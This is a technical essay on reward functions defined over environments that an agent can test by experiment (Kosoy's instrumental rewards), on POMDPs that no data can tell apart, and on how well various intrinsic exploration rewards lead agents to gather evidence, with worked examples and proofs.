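Ignoring the last step of a ten-step state gives a nine-step state. An infinite-horizon state is a sequence of states, one for each horizon, in which ignoring the last step of any state gives the one before it. It specifies the response to every possible sequence of actions, so the infinite-horizon states are all the possible environments with the given actions and observations. Two environments are close when their predictions nearly agree up to a distant horizon. The set of environments is *compact* in this sense of closeness, meaning that any infinite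 sequence of environments has a subsequence that converges to some environment.

### Which rewards have an experiment

An *instrumental reward function* assigns each environment a value and is both affine and continuous. *Affine* means that the value of a lottery between two environments is the average of their values, weighted by the lottery's probabilities. *Continuous* means that if a sequence of environments converges to some environment, their values converge to that environment's value.

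Kosoy defends the first condition with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, under which an agent with consistent preferences between lotteries ranks them by expected value. No experiment can distinguish the centre of the square from a lottery between two corners. If the agent values the lottery at the average of the two corners' values, it must value the centre at that average too. Otherwise its reward again depends on something no observation could reveal.

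The experiments are *terminable policies*. At each step, such a policy either acts or stops, and in every environment it stops eventually with probability 1. The agent then looks up a score r(h) for the history h it has collected. If π is the policy and μ is the environment at the start, the average score is

R(μ) = E[ r(h) ], where h is the history that π produces in μ.

Theorem 1 says that the two ideas match:

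- For every terminable policy and every bounded score, the average score is a continuous affine function of the starting environment.
- For every continuous affine reward with values in [0, 1], some terminable policy and some score with values in [−2, 2] give an average equal to the reward in every environment.

The column criterion applies to the same question when the experiment is fixed and the table of probabilities is known. Here the agent does not know the probabilities and can choose any experiment.

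The first half of the theorem is easier to prove. A lottery between two environments averages the probabilities of all histories, and therefore the scores, so the average score is affine. For continuity, the proof shows that for any ε > 0, a terminable policy's run has probability at most ε of exceeding some fixed number of steps, which is the same for every environment. Otherwise, for some ε, there would be a sequence of environments in which the run exceeds 10, 100, 1,000 steps and so on, each time with probability above ε. By compactness, a subsequence would converge to an environment where the run has probability at least ε of never ending, so the policy would not be terminable. Steps beyond some horizon therefore have almost no effect on the average score in any environment.

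The second half starts by cutting the reward off at a finite horizon. Because the reward is continuous on a compact set, events after step n can change it by at most ε_n, which shrinks to zero as n grows. Kosoy shows that some affine reward that depends only on the first n steps is within 1.5ε_n of the true one.

The next step finds an experiment for each finite-horizon reward. The difficulty is that the agent can try only one action at a time, while the reward may depend on how the environment would respond to several. The solution is to pick the action at random, with probability proportional to how much the response to that action can move the reward. For example, suppose the two-button machine has the reward

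(1 + p_L − p_R)/2,

which compares the buttons. The two buttons can move this reward equally far, so the agent tosses a coin. If it presses the left button, it scores 1 for light and 0 for dark. If it presses the right button, it scores 0 for light and 1 for dark. The average is ½·p_L + ½·(1 − p_R), which is the reward, although the agent never pressed more than one button. For longer horizons, the agent repeats the procedure at every step.

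The last step writes the true reward as a first finite-horizon approximation plus an infinite series of corrections, each of which extends the horizon. Kosoy chooses the horizons so that the largest possible sizes of the corrections, δ₁, δ₂ and so on, add up to less than 1. Let C be 1 plus this total. The agent runs the experiment for the first approximation with probability 1/C and the experiment for the k-th correction with probability δ_k/C, and multiplies the resulting score by C. The average result then equals the true reward exactly. The results lie in [−2, 2] because C is below 2, and the run always ends because each experiment has a finite horizon.

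This trick can handle an endless future. Suppose the reward increases by 2⁻ⁿ for each step n ≥ 1 at which a lamp lights. The agent draws n with probability 2⁻ⁿ, watches for n steps, and estimates the reward as 1 if the lamp lights at step n and 0 otherwise. This estimate is unbiased and takes two steps on average.

The theorem guarantees only that the estimate has the right average. It doesn't limit the number of runs the agent needs for a precise answer, and the agent can't always return to the same starting state for another run. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a computer could calculate the policy and the scores. Kosoy assumes this separately where she needs it.

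### What the two conditions rule out

Suppose the agent may toss a coin only once, and the reward is the square of p, the probability of heads. A coin with p = 1/2 has a reward of 1/4. A 50/50 lottery between a two-headed coin and a two-tailed coin has an average reward of 1/2, because p² is 1 for one coin and 0 for the other. But both cases produce heads half the time, so they are the same instrumental state, which can have only one value. With one toss, the agent can only estimate rewards of the form a + bp. The closest of these to p² is p − 1/8, which is off by 1/8 when p is 0, 1/2 or 1.

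A second toss removes the problem, as a second look did for the beeping box, because a score of 1 for two heads and 0 otherwise averages p². So affinity rules out a reward such as p² only when the reward needs more tests of the present state than the environment allows.

Similarly, the agent can't estimate the reward "1 if the two buttons do the same thing, otherwise 0" from one press of the two-button machine. The average reward is 1 for an even mix of "neither works" and "both work", and 0 for an even mix of "only the left works" and "only the right works", but both mixes are at the centre of the square. If the machine doesn't change between presses, the agent can press both buttons and compare the results.

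Continuity rules out a reward of 1 if the machine's alarm ever rings and 0 if it never does, when there is no startup inspection to reveal which will happen. An alarm that rings at step 1,000 looks the same as a silent one for 999 steps, and a later alarm looks the same for longer. As the delay grows, these environments converge to the silent one, but their reward stays at 1 while the silent one's is 0. Waiting for the alarm and then scoring 1 doesn't work as an experiment, because it never ends if the alarm is silent. Any experiment that does end has almost certainly ended by some step N in the silent environment, so it gives almost the same average there as it does when the alarm rings after step N. Since the correct values are 0 and 1, its worst-case bias is at least 1/2.

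The agent could estimate this reward if the inspection were restored, or if late alarms counted for less, as late flashes do in the lamp example, where the weights are 2⁻ⁿ.

Both exclusions depend on requiring the estimate to be right in every environment. An agent that starts with some knowledge of its environment can do better. If it knows that the coin's p is either 0 or 1/2, then p² equals p/2, and one toss is enough. If it knows that the alarm rings within ten steps or not at all, it can wait ten steps. The theorem describes rewards for an agent that rules out no environment. This standard is severe, but it is the natural one for a reward that is supposed to keep its meaning whatever the agent discovers.

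### When the experiment has a bounded expected length

A terminable policy always stops, but its average running time can still be infinite. In the lamp example, the reward is still continuous and affine if the weights are changed from 2⁻ⁿ to 0.61/n², which also add up to 1. The rewards of an environment where the lamp never lights and one where it lights at every step from n onwards then differ by more than 0.6/n, and the agent can only detect the difference in runs of at least n steps. If scores lie between −2 and 2, at least 0.15/n of the runs in the dark environment must last n steps or more. The average run length is the sum, over all n, of the probability that a run lasts at least n steps. This is at least 0.15 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit, so the average is infinite. A wider range of scores would change the constant 0.15, but the average would still be infinite.

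Kosoy's bound on regret requires experiments with a bounded average length. She writes that she knows no elegant description of all the rewards that have such an experiment, but Proposition 5 gives a sufficient condition. For a fixed λ between 0 and 1, the distance between two environments is the largest value, over all horizons n, of λⁿ times the total variation distance between their n-step states. If the reward is affine and never differs between two environments by more than a fixed multiple L of their distance, some experiment with bounded scores estimates it, and one bound on that experiment's average length holds in every environment.

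The condition forces the importance of the future to fade at a geometric rate. Environments that agree for n steps are at most λⁿ⁺¹ apart, so everything after step n can change the reward by at most Lλⁿ⁺¹. Summing the bound in the proof gives an average length of at most

1.5 · L · λ(1 + λ)/(1 − λ)².

For the lamp with weights 2⁻ⁿ, the formula gives about 43 steps with the best choice of λ, but the experiment described above takes only two. The formula therefore shows that a limit exists, but it is a poor estimate of how long a well-designed experiment would take.

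The scores may also need a wider range. In this construction, their absolute values can exceed 2 by an amount that depends on L and λ. With L = 1 and λ = 0.9, the proof allows scores of up to about 27 and an average length of up to about 257 steps. λ describes the shape of the reward and is separate from the agent's discount factor γ. Kosoy keeps the reward fixed while γ approaches 1 and leaves open what happens if λ and γ approach 1 together.

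### When a test destroys what it measures

Theorem 1 concerns the state in which the experiment begins. Kosoy illustrates this with Clippy, an agent that wants paperclips. Clippy has a closed box with levers on the outside that control manipulators inside. The manipulators bend scrap metal, and the sounds they make give only hints about what is happening. Mice run around inside and wreak havoc. Opening the shutter on the box's window shows Clippy the shape of the metal, but it also makes the manipulators move chaotically and ruin that shape. Clippy can't steer them while the shutter is open.

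The number of paperclips in the box is an instrumental reward because Clippy can open the shutter and count them. But the count is out of date as soon as Clippy has it, so an agent that wanted to be sure of its reward at every moment would keep opening the shutter and never have any paperclips.

Clippy can use what the test teaches it about the levers. Suppose it repeats one routine 100 times from the same starting position, opens the shutter after each attempt, and finds a paperclip 80 times. It has ruined all 80, but it now has an estimate of 0.8 for the routine's success rate, with a standard error of 0.04. It can then run the routine with the shutter closed and have good reason to believe it is making paperclips, though it never sees them. If the mice might have learned new habits, it will have to test and ruin another batch now and then. As Kosoy points out, the paperclips have to stay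 hidden most of the time.

So an agent can have a perfect test for its reward and still do best by rarely using it. This would be impossible to express in a theory where reward depended only on the agent's observations, because paperclips behind a closed shutter would be worth no more than an empty box that made the same sounds.

### Two models that no data can separate

Kosoy gives a philosophical reason for distrusting the names of hidden states, and Shaw, Manderson and colleagues (2026) give a practical one in *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability*. They study an agent that knows only which actions and observations exist. It acts at random for a long time and tries to work out the hidden states and their probabilities from the record of its actions and observations.

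Their method first builds a *predictive state representation*, a model that describes the agent's situation by its predictions for future sequences of actions and observations, much as instrumental states do. The method builds this model from a large table of how often each sequence of observations follows each sequence of actions. Under the paper's assumptions, the rank of this table (the largest number of rows of which none is a weighted sum of the others) equals the number of hidden states. The table determines the matrices of the underlying POMDP only up to an unknown change of coordinates. The agent then looks for coordinates in which the observation probabilities belong to individual states.

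This last step works for states that look different. When several states give the same observations under every action whose transition matrix is invertible, the method can't separate them, so it groups them into one cell of a partition. It recovers the probability of being in each cell, but not how that probability divides among the cell's states. Shaw and colleagues construct two different POMDPs that produce the same data, which shows that this limit doesn't come from their method.

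Both POMDPs have three states. The action *sense* shows 1 in state 1 and 0 in the others, and leaves the state alone. The action *reset* shows the same readings but always moves to state 1. The third action, *float′*, always shows 0 and moves at random. Only the probabilities for float′ differ:

| Float′ from | First model: to states 1, 2, 3 | Second model: to states 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.074, 0.526 |
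| State 2 | 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 | 0, 0.474, 0.526 |
| State 3 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.475, 0.399, 0.126 |

Shaw and colleagues prove that an infinitely long record of random exploration has the same frequencies under both models. The models therefore make the same predictions for every sequence of actions, so no better exploration policy could distinguish them.

The matrix that converts one model into the other shows how their states correspond. State 1 is the same in both. State 2 of the second model behaves like state 3 of the first. State 3 of the second model behaves like a mixture of the first model's state 2, with probability 0.95, and state 3, with probability 0.05. The models therefore differ in which conditions are basic and which are mixtures, and the agent cannot tell from anything it could observe which model is right.

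The agent can still estimate a reward that distinguishes states 2 and 3. Suppose it uses the first model and the reward is 1 in state 2 and 0 elsewhere. The agent senses once. If the reading is 1, it records a score of 0 and stops. If the reading is 0, it floats, senses again, and records a score of 2 for a reading of 1 and 0 otherwise. The score averages 1 from state 2, where floating leads to state 1 half the time, and 0 from state 3, where a single float never leads to state 1.

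In the second model, the same experiment averages 0, 0 and 0.95 in the three states, which is the same instrumental reward expressed in that model's states. Confusion arises only if a designer looking at the second model decides that its third state must be the valuable one and assigns it a reward of 1. That reward can also be estimated, but it is a different one, equal to about 1.05 in state 2 of the first model. The difference is small here but could be larger with other pairs of models, and the designer could never determine from the data which number was intended.

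Shaw and colleagues also ran simulations in which a designer chooses a goal after the agent has learned its model. In one, the agent had to stay in the middle of a hallway, where its readings are ambiguous. When they rewarded the readings typical of the middle, the planner kept making unnecessary resets. An agent that doesn't know where it is expects the same mixture of readings as one standing in the middle, so the planner expected as much reward from losing track of its position as from staying there. When they rewarded the learned middle state instead, the planner behaved correctly once it had enough data. The beeping box posed the same difficulty for an agent with a single look, but a model of the dynamics lets the agent use more than one reading.

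### Values that no experiment reaches

The obvious objection to defining rewards this way is that people care about things they could never check. Suppose Alice puts medicine on a ship that will never return or send a message. Once it has sailed, nothing she could ever observe depends on whether the medicine arrives safely. The two outcomes belong to the same instrumental state, so an instrumental reward must assign them the same value. A semi-instrumental reward, which can also depend on Alice's remembered history, helps a little because it can assign value to her having packed the medicine, but it still can't assign value to the medicine's arrival.

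Kosoy's comparison with the Flying Spaghetti Monster seems too hasty when applied to the ship example. The medicine will make a great difference to the passengers, and Alice may have excellent evidence from other voyages about how well medicine travels, even though she has no test of this particular shipment.

A more modest version of the reply holds up better. An agent can't learn a value of this kind from its own experiments, so no theorem can guarantee that it will come to do nearly as well as an informed agent. Kosoy accepts that an agent which maximises expected reward under its prior can have such values if we no longer require that guarantee. Alice can act sensibly on her beliefs about ships, though she will never find out if they are wrong about this one.

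### What happens after the agent is gone

Kosoy treats the agent's own destruction as the most serious case. She imagines a bodyguard robot whose main goal is to keep someone alive. When assassins shoot, the robot can stop the bullets only with its own body. Blocking them may well be the best policy, but the robot would be destroyed and couldn't observe the result.

The simplest way to include death in the theory is to add a special observation that the agent always receives after it is destroyed and never before. All the ways of being dead then give identical predictions, so they form a single instrumental state with a single reward. This leads to strange behaviour. Suppose a bodyguard robot's reward is 1 if it survives and its client is alive, 0 if it survives and the client is dead, and 0.5 if it is destroyed, whatever happens to the client. When the client is about to be shot, the robot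 prefers destruction at 0.5 to survival at 0, so it jumps in front of the bullets. It jumps even when it knows that the bullets will pass through it and kill the client anyway. If its destruction is worth 0 instead, it has no reason to jump.

Kosoy considers three solutions. In the first, the agent models itself after death as a ghost that still receives observations but can't affect anything. For instance, an AI that watches a room through a camera might imagine the video continuing after its shutdown. Different outcomes then lead to different instrumental states, so self-sacrifice can make sense. She calls this a very fragile construct and doubts that it would guarantee reasonable behaviour.

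The second way is to give up on learnability, as with Alice's ship. The model can then have many dead states that look alike but have different rewards. This gives the robot the right preferences at once, but doesn't guarantee that it will learn to act well.

The third way uses *delegative reinforcement learning*, in which an agent can hand decisions to an external adviser and so avoid the irreversible mistakes that the adviser knows about. Kosoy would allow any rewards for dead states. Rewards for living states would still depend only on the instrumental state, and the agent would have to know a safe way to estimate them. She thinks a proof of learnability under such assumptions is plausible but doesn't give one. If the adviser recommended shutting the agent down, the agent would help.

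The adviser looks the most promising of the three, but it changes the problem. The robot would learn what its death is worth from someone else's advice, and it still couldn't learn this from its own experiments.

### Carrying a reward from one model to another

Instrumental rewards have the same meaning in every model, but people usually specify a reward by starting with one model of the world and saying which of its states are good. In 2011, de Blanc studied what happens when an agent with such a reward replaces its model with a new one, and called this an "ontological crisis". Kosoy avoids the crisis by defining rewards on all environments from the start. A designer with only one model in mind still has to extend the reward from that model to all environments.

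Geometrically, the states of the designer's model are a few points in the space of all environments, and the designer has to extend an affine function from those points to the whole space. If one state behaves like a lottery over the others, its reward must be the average of their rewards, weighted by the lottery's probabilities. If the designer gave it a different reward, no instrumental reward can match the designer's choices.

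If there is no such conflict, there are usually too many answers. Suppose the designer of the two-button machine has thought of only two states, "neither button works", worth 0, and "both buttons work", worth 1. For any w between 0 and 1, the reward

w·p_L + (1 − w)·p_R

agrees with both values and stays between 0 and 1. The agent then discovers a machine on which only the left button works. That machine is worth w, and the designer never said what w was.

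De Blanc proposed a way to carry a reward from one POMDP to another. Kosoy doesn't know whether his method respects lotteries between states, and sees no reason why it should. She suggests choosing the extension that varies as little as possible, but warns that the natural measures of variation often leave ties. Here, every w between 0 and 1 ties, because each gives a reward that varies by exactly 1 across the square. She also suggests preferring the extension whose experiment can be written as the shortest computer program. That would probably favour "press the left button and score 1 for light" or the same rule for the right button, since an intermediate w needs a random choice between them. But it doesn't determine which button, and the designer's wishes seem unlikely to depend on the length of a program.

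Theorem 1 characterizes the testable rewards, but it doesn't help a designer find the one they had in mind. This seems a more serious gap than the one about destruction, because it affects every attempt to use the theory.

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy (2023) still regards instrumental rewards as a setting in which agents can provably learn, but says their drawback is the lack of a simple, natural way to specify them. She now starts from *hidden rewards*, which a designer attaches to the states of a chosen and possibly incomplete model of the world. Hidden rewards are easy to write down, but many are unlearnable, and she cites Example 1 as a warning. She leaves open which hidden rewards agree with some semi-instrumental reward in every environment that fits the designer's model. Those rewards would be both easy to specify and possible to test.

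*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* adds the condition that the model a designer chooses to express their values shouldn't restrict what the agent can observe, because the actual environment might not satisfy that restriction. Kosoy calls a model "undogmatic" if it is compatible with every possible environment. The full set of instrumental states is one example, though an unwieldy one, and a later note reports a way to construct many others, some with finitely many states.

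## Proofs and calculations comparing whole policies

In Kosoy's theorem, the agent can choose a different experiment for each reward. An agent that runs only once has less freedom, because its first action may permanently rule out others and it has to answer every later question from the one history it collected. So the natural comparison is between whole policies, judged by the evidence they leave the agent with.

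### When one policy can stand in for another

Write K(π, t) for the experiment of running policy π for t steps and recording the history. Viteri and colleagues say that π *dominates* another policy ρ when, for every number of steps n,

inf_t δ(K(π, t), K(ρ, n)) = 0,

where δ is Le Cam's deficiency. In words, an agent that follows π for long enough can garble its history into a nearly perfect imitation of ρ's first n steps. The imitation has to be accurate in every possible world, and the agent has to produce it without knowing which world it is in.

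For example, suppose a hidden bit never changes. One policy reads it once with a perfect sensor, and another reads it forever with a sensor that errs 20% of the time. A majority vote over 25 noisy readings is wrong less than 0.1% of the time, and more readings bring the error as close to zero as the agent likes, so the policy with the noisy sensor dominates the one with the perfect sensor. The policy with the perfect sensor also dominates the noisy one, because anyone who knows the bit can simulate noisy readings of it. Domination is *strict* when it holds in only one direction.

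The agent reproduces the data ρ would have recorded from the original starting point, including data from actions that are no longer available. This doesn't make those actions available again.

The definition also treats waiting as free, which is a big concession. Greenshtein (1996), in *Comparison of Sequential Experiments*, shows what it hides. A statistician must decide between two hypotheses, A and B, and can take two readings:

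| | Probability of a 1 under A | Probability of a 1 under B |
|---|---|---|
| Weak reading | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Strong reading | 1/4 | 3/4 |

The first reading is free and the second costs money. A statistician can have reason to start with the weak reading, even though the strong one is better to have alone and the order makes no difference once both are taken. Suppose the statistician chooses A if the first reading is 0, and otherwise pays for the second and chooses B only if that is also 1. In either order, the probability of wrongly choosing B when A is true is 1/12, and the probability of missing B when B is true is 1/2. The order affects only the cost. When B is true, the statistician pays for a second reading with probability 2/3 if the weak one comes first and 3/4 if the strong one does. Greenshtein finds costs for which no procedure that starts with the strong reading does at least as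 well under both hypotheses.

He therefore requires the imitation to produce each result before the next real one arrives. For a strong and a weak reading that are independent and can come in either order, he proves that starting with the strong one is at least as good exactly when the strong one is equivalent to the weak one plus an independent extra reading. A measurement with a normally distributed error of variance 1 meets this condition because it is equivalent to two independent measurements of variance 2, one of which the statistician can save for later.

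The two orders are equivalent under Viteri and colleagues' definition. That definition suits the question of what an agent could ever find out, but an agent that has to earn reward while it learns needs a standard closer to Greenshtein's.

### What domination means for rewards

Suppose that n steps of ρ give an unbiased estimate of some reward of the starting state, using scores between m and M. If π dominates ρ, then for any ε > 0 an agent can follow π until it can imitate those n steps to within ε. It can then garble its history and apply the same scores to the result.

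As with single experiments, the imitation adds a bias of at most (M − m) · ε in every world. The agent can make ε as small as it likes, so the dominating policy can provide any bounded estimate that the dominated policy can, with arbitrarily small bias. Viteri and colleagues don't discuss rewards of this kind, but the result follows directly from the definition of deficiency.

The experiments in Kosoy's theorem use scores between −2 and 2. They have no fixed length, but for any η > 0 there is a number of steps within which they end with probability at least 1 − η in every environment. Stopping them after that many steps and scoring unfinished runs as 0 adds a bias of at most 2η, and imitating the shortened experiments to within ε adds at most 4ε. A policy that dominates every other policy, which Viteri and colleagues call *completely exploring*, would therefore let the agent estimate every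 instrumental reward with as little bias as it wanted.

The converse fails, because an agent can sometimes get an unbiased estimate from a policy that imitates the relevant experiment badly. For example, if an agent chooses every action at random with equal probabilities, any plan for n steps has some chance of occurring. The agent can correct for that chance by multiplying each history's score by the ratio of the history's probability under the plan to its probability under random action. The agent can calculate this ratio because the probabilities of the world's responses cancel out. The corrected estimate has the right average in every world.

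With two actions and ten steps, though, the ratio can be as large as 1,024. The agent would nearly always record 0 and, on rare occasions, a very large number. If it could restart its life thousands of times, it could average these numbers. With one life it gets only one of them, so it helps very little that the average over many lives would be correct. Deficiency is the better measure here because large scores can't make up for rare evidence when it is used.

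### The alarm machine

The alarm machine shows how much an agent can lose with its first action, which permanently commits it to either the inspection or the display. After that, the display updates on every other step, and on the steps in between the agent hears whether the alarm is ringing.

Viteri and colleagues prove that a policy that inspects at startup with probability s has a deficiency of exactly (1 − s)/2 relative to the inspection experiment, however long the agent then watches. The deficiency is 0.1 for a policy that inspects 80% of the time and 0.5 for one that never inspects.

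For the lower bound, fix any time t and compare two worlds, one where the alarm never rings and one where it rings after t. If the agent inspected, it got different answers in the two worlds. If it didn't, its history up to t has the same distribution in both. The two distributions of histories are therefore s apart in total variation, while the two inspection answers the agent has to imitate are 1 apart. Garbling cannot increase a distance. So if the imitation is off by at most ε in each world,

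1 ≤ s + 2ε,

which gives ε ≥ (1 − s)/2. The agent achieves this by copying the answer when it has one and tossing a coin when it hasn't.

Always inspecting dominates every other policy. An agent that always inspects knows the startup answer, hears the same alarm as agents following other policies, and knows the probability of each display reading, so it can simulate what the display would have shown.

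An agent that inspects also learns the reward "1 if the alarm ever rings, otherwise 0" exactly. For an agent that never inspects, the worst-case bias is at least 1/2 at every finite time, as it was without the inspection option. A complete infinite record would determine this reward, but the agent never has such a record.

An agent that inspects 1% of the time could score 100 for an inspection that predicts an alarm and 0 for everything else. This estimate is unbiased, but its variance is 99 if the alarm is going to ring. If the agent keeps its scores between 0 and 1, its worst-case bias is at least 0.495, nearly as bad as if it never inspected.

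### Two bits and one reading

On the alarm machine, one startup choice is best for learning everything. Viteri and colleagues give a second example with no such choice. The world consists of two hidden bits. With its first action, the agent chooses which bit to see, and every later observation is 0, whatever it does.

If a policy reads the first bit with probability s, its remaining errors are

- (1 − s)/2 for the experiment that reads the first bit
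- s/2 for the experiment that reads the second

These always add up to 1/2, so at least one is 1/4 or more. Raising s helps with one bit and hurts with the other by the same amount. As a result, no policy strictly dominates any other, and no policy is completely exploring.

The four worlds are the four corners of the two-button machine's square, for an agent that gets only one press. An agent that rules out no environment, as in Kosoy's theorem, has to allow for these four too, so it has no completely exploring policy either. Each instrumental reward function has an experiment suited to it, but the agent can't run all of these experiments well in one lifetime. An agent that cares about the first bit should read the first bit. If it doesn't yet know which bit it will care about, tossing a coin to choose which one to read limits the error for either bit to 1/4. If its reward is 1 when the bits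 match and 0 otherwise, no policy gets the worst-case bias below 1/2.

### Exploration rewards that lead agents to miss evidence

Programmers often encourage agents to explore by giving them an *intrinsic reward*, which measures something about the agent's own experience, such as how surprising it was. Viteri and colleagues ask whether a policy that perfectly maximises such a reward can still be strictly dominated. They don't consider whether a learning program would find that policy. Several popular rewards fail this test on the alarm machine.

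**Count bonuses** give more reward for observations the agent has rarely seen. Here, an observation that has already occurred N times gives a bonus of 1/√(N + 1). After an inspection the display stays blank, so the agent sees almost nothing but zeros, and the bonus for seeing them shrinks. With the display on, the agent can spread its observations over more labels. Over 10,000 steps, an agent that inspects earns a total bonus of at most 202, while one that uses the display instead can earn at least 278. For any horizon of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises the total bonus skips inspection.

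**Prediction rewards** are given for observations to which the agent assigned a low probability. One such reward is −log₂ of that probability. At startup, an inspection shows the answer together with a random colour, and the display shows a random digit and colour. Under the prior that Viteri and colleagues use, each choice has four equally likely results, so the agent gets exactly 2 bits whether it sees the answer or only noise. After that, each display update gives an average of 1 bit if the display is on and nothing if it is off. For every discount factor, a policy maximises this reward if and only if it never inspects.

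**Empowerment** measures how much the agent's actions can influence what it later observes. The agent can choose the digit on an active display, so it has one bit of influence at every display step. A policy that inspects with probability s has a long-run average empowerment of (1 − s)/2 bits per step. The same formula gives the policy's remaining error, so on this machine an agent that maximises its empowerment also maximises its remaining error.

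Viteri and colleagues designed small environments in which three other rewards fail. Each has one hidden bit, which the agent can read only with its first action.

- The *maximum occupancy principle* rewards random actions and random transitions. In the example, the agent can read the bit or jump at random to one of two other states. The reward is highest when all three outcomes are equally likely, so the agent reads the bit only a third of the time.
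- *State-visitation entropy* rewards an even spread over states. Reading the bit takes the agent to one definite state, and a random jump spreads it evenly over two, so the best policy always jumps.
- *Diversity Is All You Need* rewards a set of skills that an observer can tell apart by the states they reach. With two skills, only one can ever read the bit, because otherwise both would sometimes reach the same state. If the agent picks a skill at random, it reads the bit at most half the time.

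The attraction to noise was already well known. Laurent Orseau designed an early knowledge-seeking agent for deterministic environments. In a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, he conceded that the agent could mistake noise for information and "stare at a detuned TV screen forever". The flaw doesn't appear in deterministic environments, because only ignorance can cause surprise there. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that rewarding entropy and rewarding information are equivalent in such environments.

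### Rewarding changes in belief

The obvious remedy is to reward the agent for changing its beliefs about which environment it is in. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, define such an agent, which maximises its expected information gain. They show that it ignores noise, avoids inescapable traps, and learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take.

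There are several ways to measure a change in belief, and they don't all work. Write q for the agent's probabilities before an observation and p for its probabilities after. Viteri and colleagues compare four measures:

- information: Σ p·log₂(p/q)
- Brier: Σ (p − q)²
- Hellinger: Σ (√p − √q)²
- absolute: Σ |p − q|

The sums run over the possible worlds. Orseau and colleagues had proposed the Hellinger and absolute versions as rewards for knowledge-seeking agents. On the alarm machine, all four lead the agent to inspect at every discount factor below 1.

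A second test separates them. A world now consists of four hidden bits, all equally likely to be 0 or 1. The agent's first action either reveals all four bits at once or reveals three of them one at a time and loses the fourth for good. Without discounting, the total rewards are:

| Reward | All four at once | Three, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 4 | 3 |
| Brier | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger | 1.5 | 1.76 |
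| Absolute | 1.88 | 3 |

Under the Hellinger and absolute rewards, the agent earns more by learning less. Under the absolute reward, one update earns at most 2, however much the agent learns from it. Learning each of the three separate bits halves the number of possible worlds and earns 1. So the agent earns more by learning in small steps, even though it then never learns the fourth bit. The same happens for all discount factors of 0.9 or more.

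Information and Brier rewards avoid this problem because their expected total depends only on the agent's beliefs at the start and at the end. Viteri and colleagues prove a general theorem about such rewards. Let Ψ be a continuous, strictly convex function of the agent's beliefs, meaning that its value at a mixture of two different beliefs is below the same mixture of its values at those beliefs. For information, Ψ is Σ p·log₂ p, and for Brier it is Σ p². If there are finitely many worlds and the prior gives each of them a positive probability, a policy that strictly dominates another has a larger expected gain in Ψ in the long run. If a completely exploring policy is available, the policies that maximise the gain are exactly the completely exploring ones.

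The proof first shows that when garbling barely reduces the expected value of Ψ, the agent can nearly undo the garbling, on average over the prior. Because there are finitely many worlds, a small enough average error also guarantees a small worst-case error. If the least likely world has probability a, an average error of ε means an error of at most ε/a in any world. With a = 0.01 and an average error of 0.001, the error in one world can still be as large as 0.1.

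With infinitely many worlds there may be no smallest probability, and the information reward may then fail to favour inspection. The alarm machine is an example. The prior gives the silent alarm a probability of 1/2 and divides the rest among the possible delays, with each delay half as likely as the one before. An agent that inspects gains one bit of information at once and another, on average, by listening. An agent that doesn't inspect gains both bits by listening. The totals are equal, so without discounting the information reward doesn't favour inspection. Discounting makes it favour inspection, but only because the information arrives sooner.

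How bad it is to skip inspection therefore depends on the standard. After ten alarm steps in which the alarm stays silent, the agent assigns a probability of 1 in 1,025 to a later alarm. An agent that trusts its prior has good reason to disregard that possibility, and by that prior, inspection would only have saved time. The remaining error of 1/2 matters to an agent that wants a guarantee in every world, including those it considers very unlikely.

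Viteri and colleagues extend the theorem to infinite classes that are compact, provided that every world has positive probability and, for the information reward, the prior has finite entropy. The class of worlds in the alarm machine example isn't compact. As the delay grows, these worlds approach one in which inspection indicates an alarm but the alarm never sounds, and the agent has ruled that world out. If the agent gave that world any positive probability, the theorem would apply and the tie would disappear, because the agent could never distinguish that world by listening from one in which inspection correctly indicates no alarm.

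Information gain also doesn't determine which actions' results the agent learns to predict. According to Viteri and colleagues, the prediction guarantee of Orseau and colleagues covers the different ways the agent could continue from the history it has reached. After reading one of the two hidden bits, an agent will see only zeros, so it can predict every possible continuation perfectly. It satisfies the guarantee but knows nothing about the other bit. Predicting the possible continuations is enough for an instrumental reward of the *present* state, which depends on nothing else. The stricter comparison matters when the agent wants to know what its starting state was worth, or what it passed up.

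### A score for every class of worlds

Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that works for any class of worlds, finite or infinite. They list countably many finite experiments T₁, T₂ and so on, chosen so that every finite experiment the agent could run is arbitrarily close to one on the list. Let ℓ_j(π) be the remaining error when the agent follows π and tries to imitate T_j. With positive weights w_j that add up to 1, the score is

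J(π) = 1 − Σ_j w_j · ℓ_j(π).

If one policy strictly dominates another, its error is no larger for any experiment on the list and smaller for at least one, so its score is higher. A score of 1 means the policy is completely exploring. When no policy is completely exploring, as with the two bits, maximising the score gives a compromise that depends on the weights.

A score just below 1 is harder to interpret. A score of 0.99 limits the error to 0.02 for an experiment with a weight of 0.5, but sets no limit for one with a weight of 0.01. The score also doesn't limit how long the agent may take to collect the evidence.

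No computer program can calculate this score for every policy, even when there are only two worlds. Suppose the worlds differ in one hidden bit, the action "wait" always shows 0, and the action "reveal" shows the bit. We can build a policy from any computer program by having the agent simulate the program's first t steps at step t, then reveal the bit if the program has halted and wait otherwise. If the program halts, the agent eventually learns the bit, so the policy scores the same as revealing it at once. If the program never halts, the agent waits forever and the score is different. A method for calculating the score to any required accuracy would therefore also determine whether any given program halts, and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

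The argument applies to every score that respects domination and ranks revealing at once above waiting forever. It relies on policies that may put off an experiment indefinitely. It doesn't imply that good policies are hard to find, since in this example the agent should obviously reveal the bit at once.

The mathematical results come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. AI systems wrote the Lean code. The computer checks the reasoning, but not whether each formula faithfully represents the corresponding published exploration method.

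### Calculations on 22 classes of worlds

Viteri and colleagues calculated the best three-step policies for 22 classes of worlds to study what happens over short lives. Each class contains four or eight worlds, and each world has two actions and two observations. They built seven of the classes by hand. In some of these, the agent chooses between two noisy sensors. In others, one reading takes an extra step, or the first action permanently commits the agent to one sensor. They generated the probabilities for the other fifteen classes at random. The calculations used the exact probabilities in every world but treated the actual world as unknown, and no agent learned from sampled experience.

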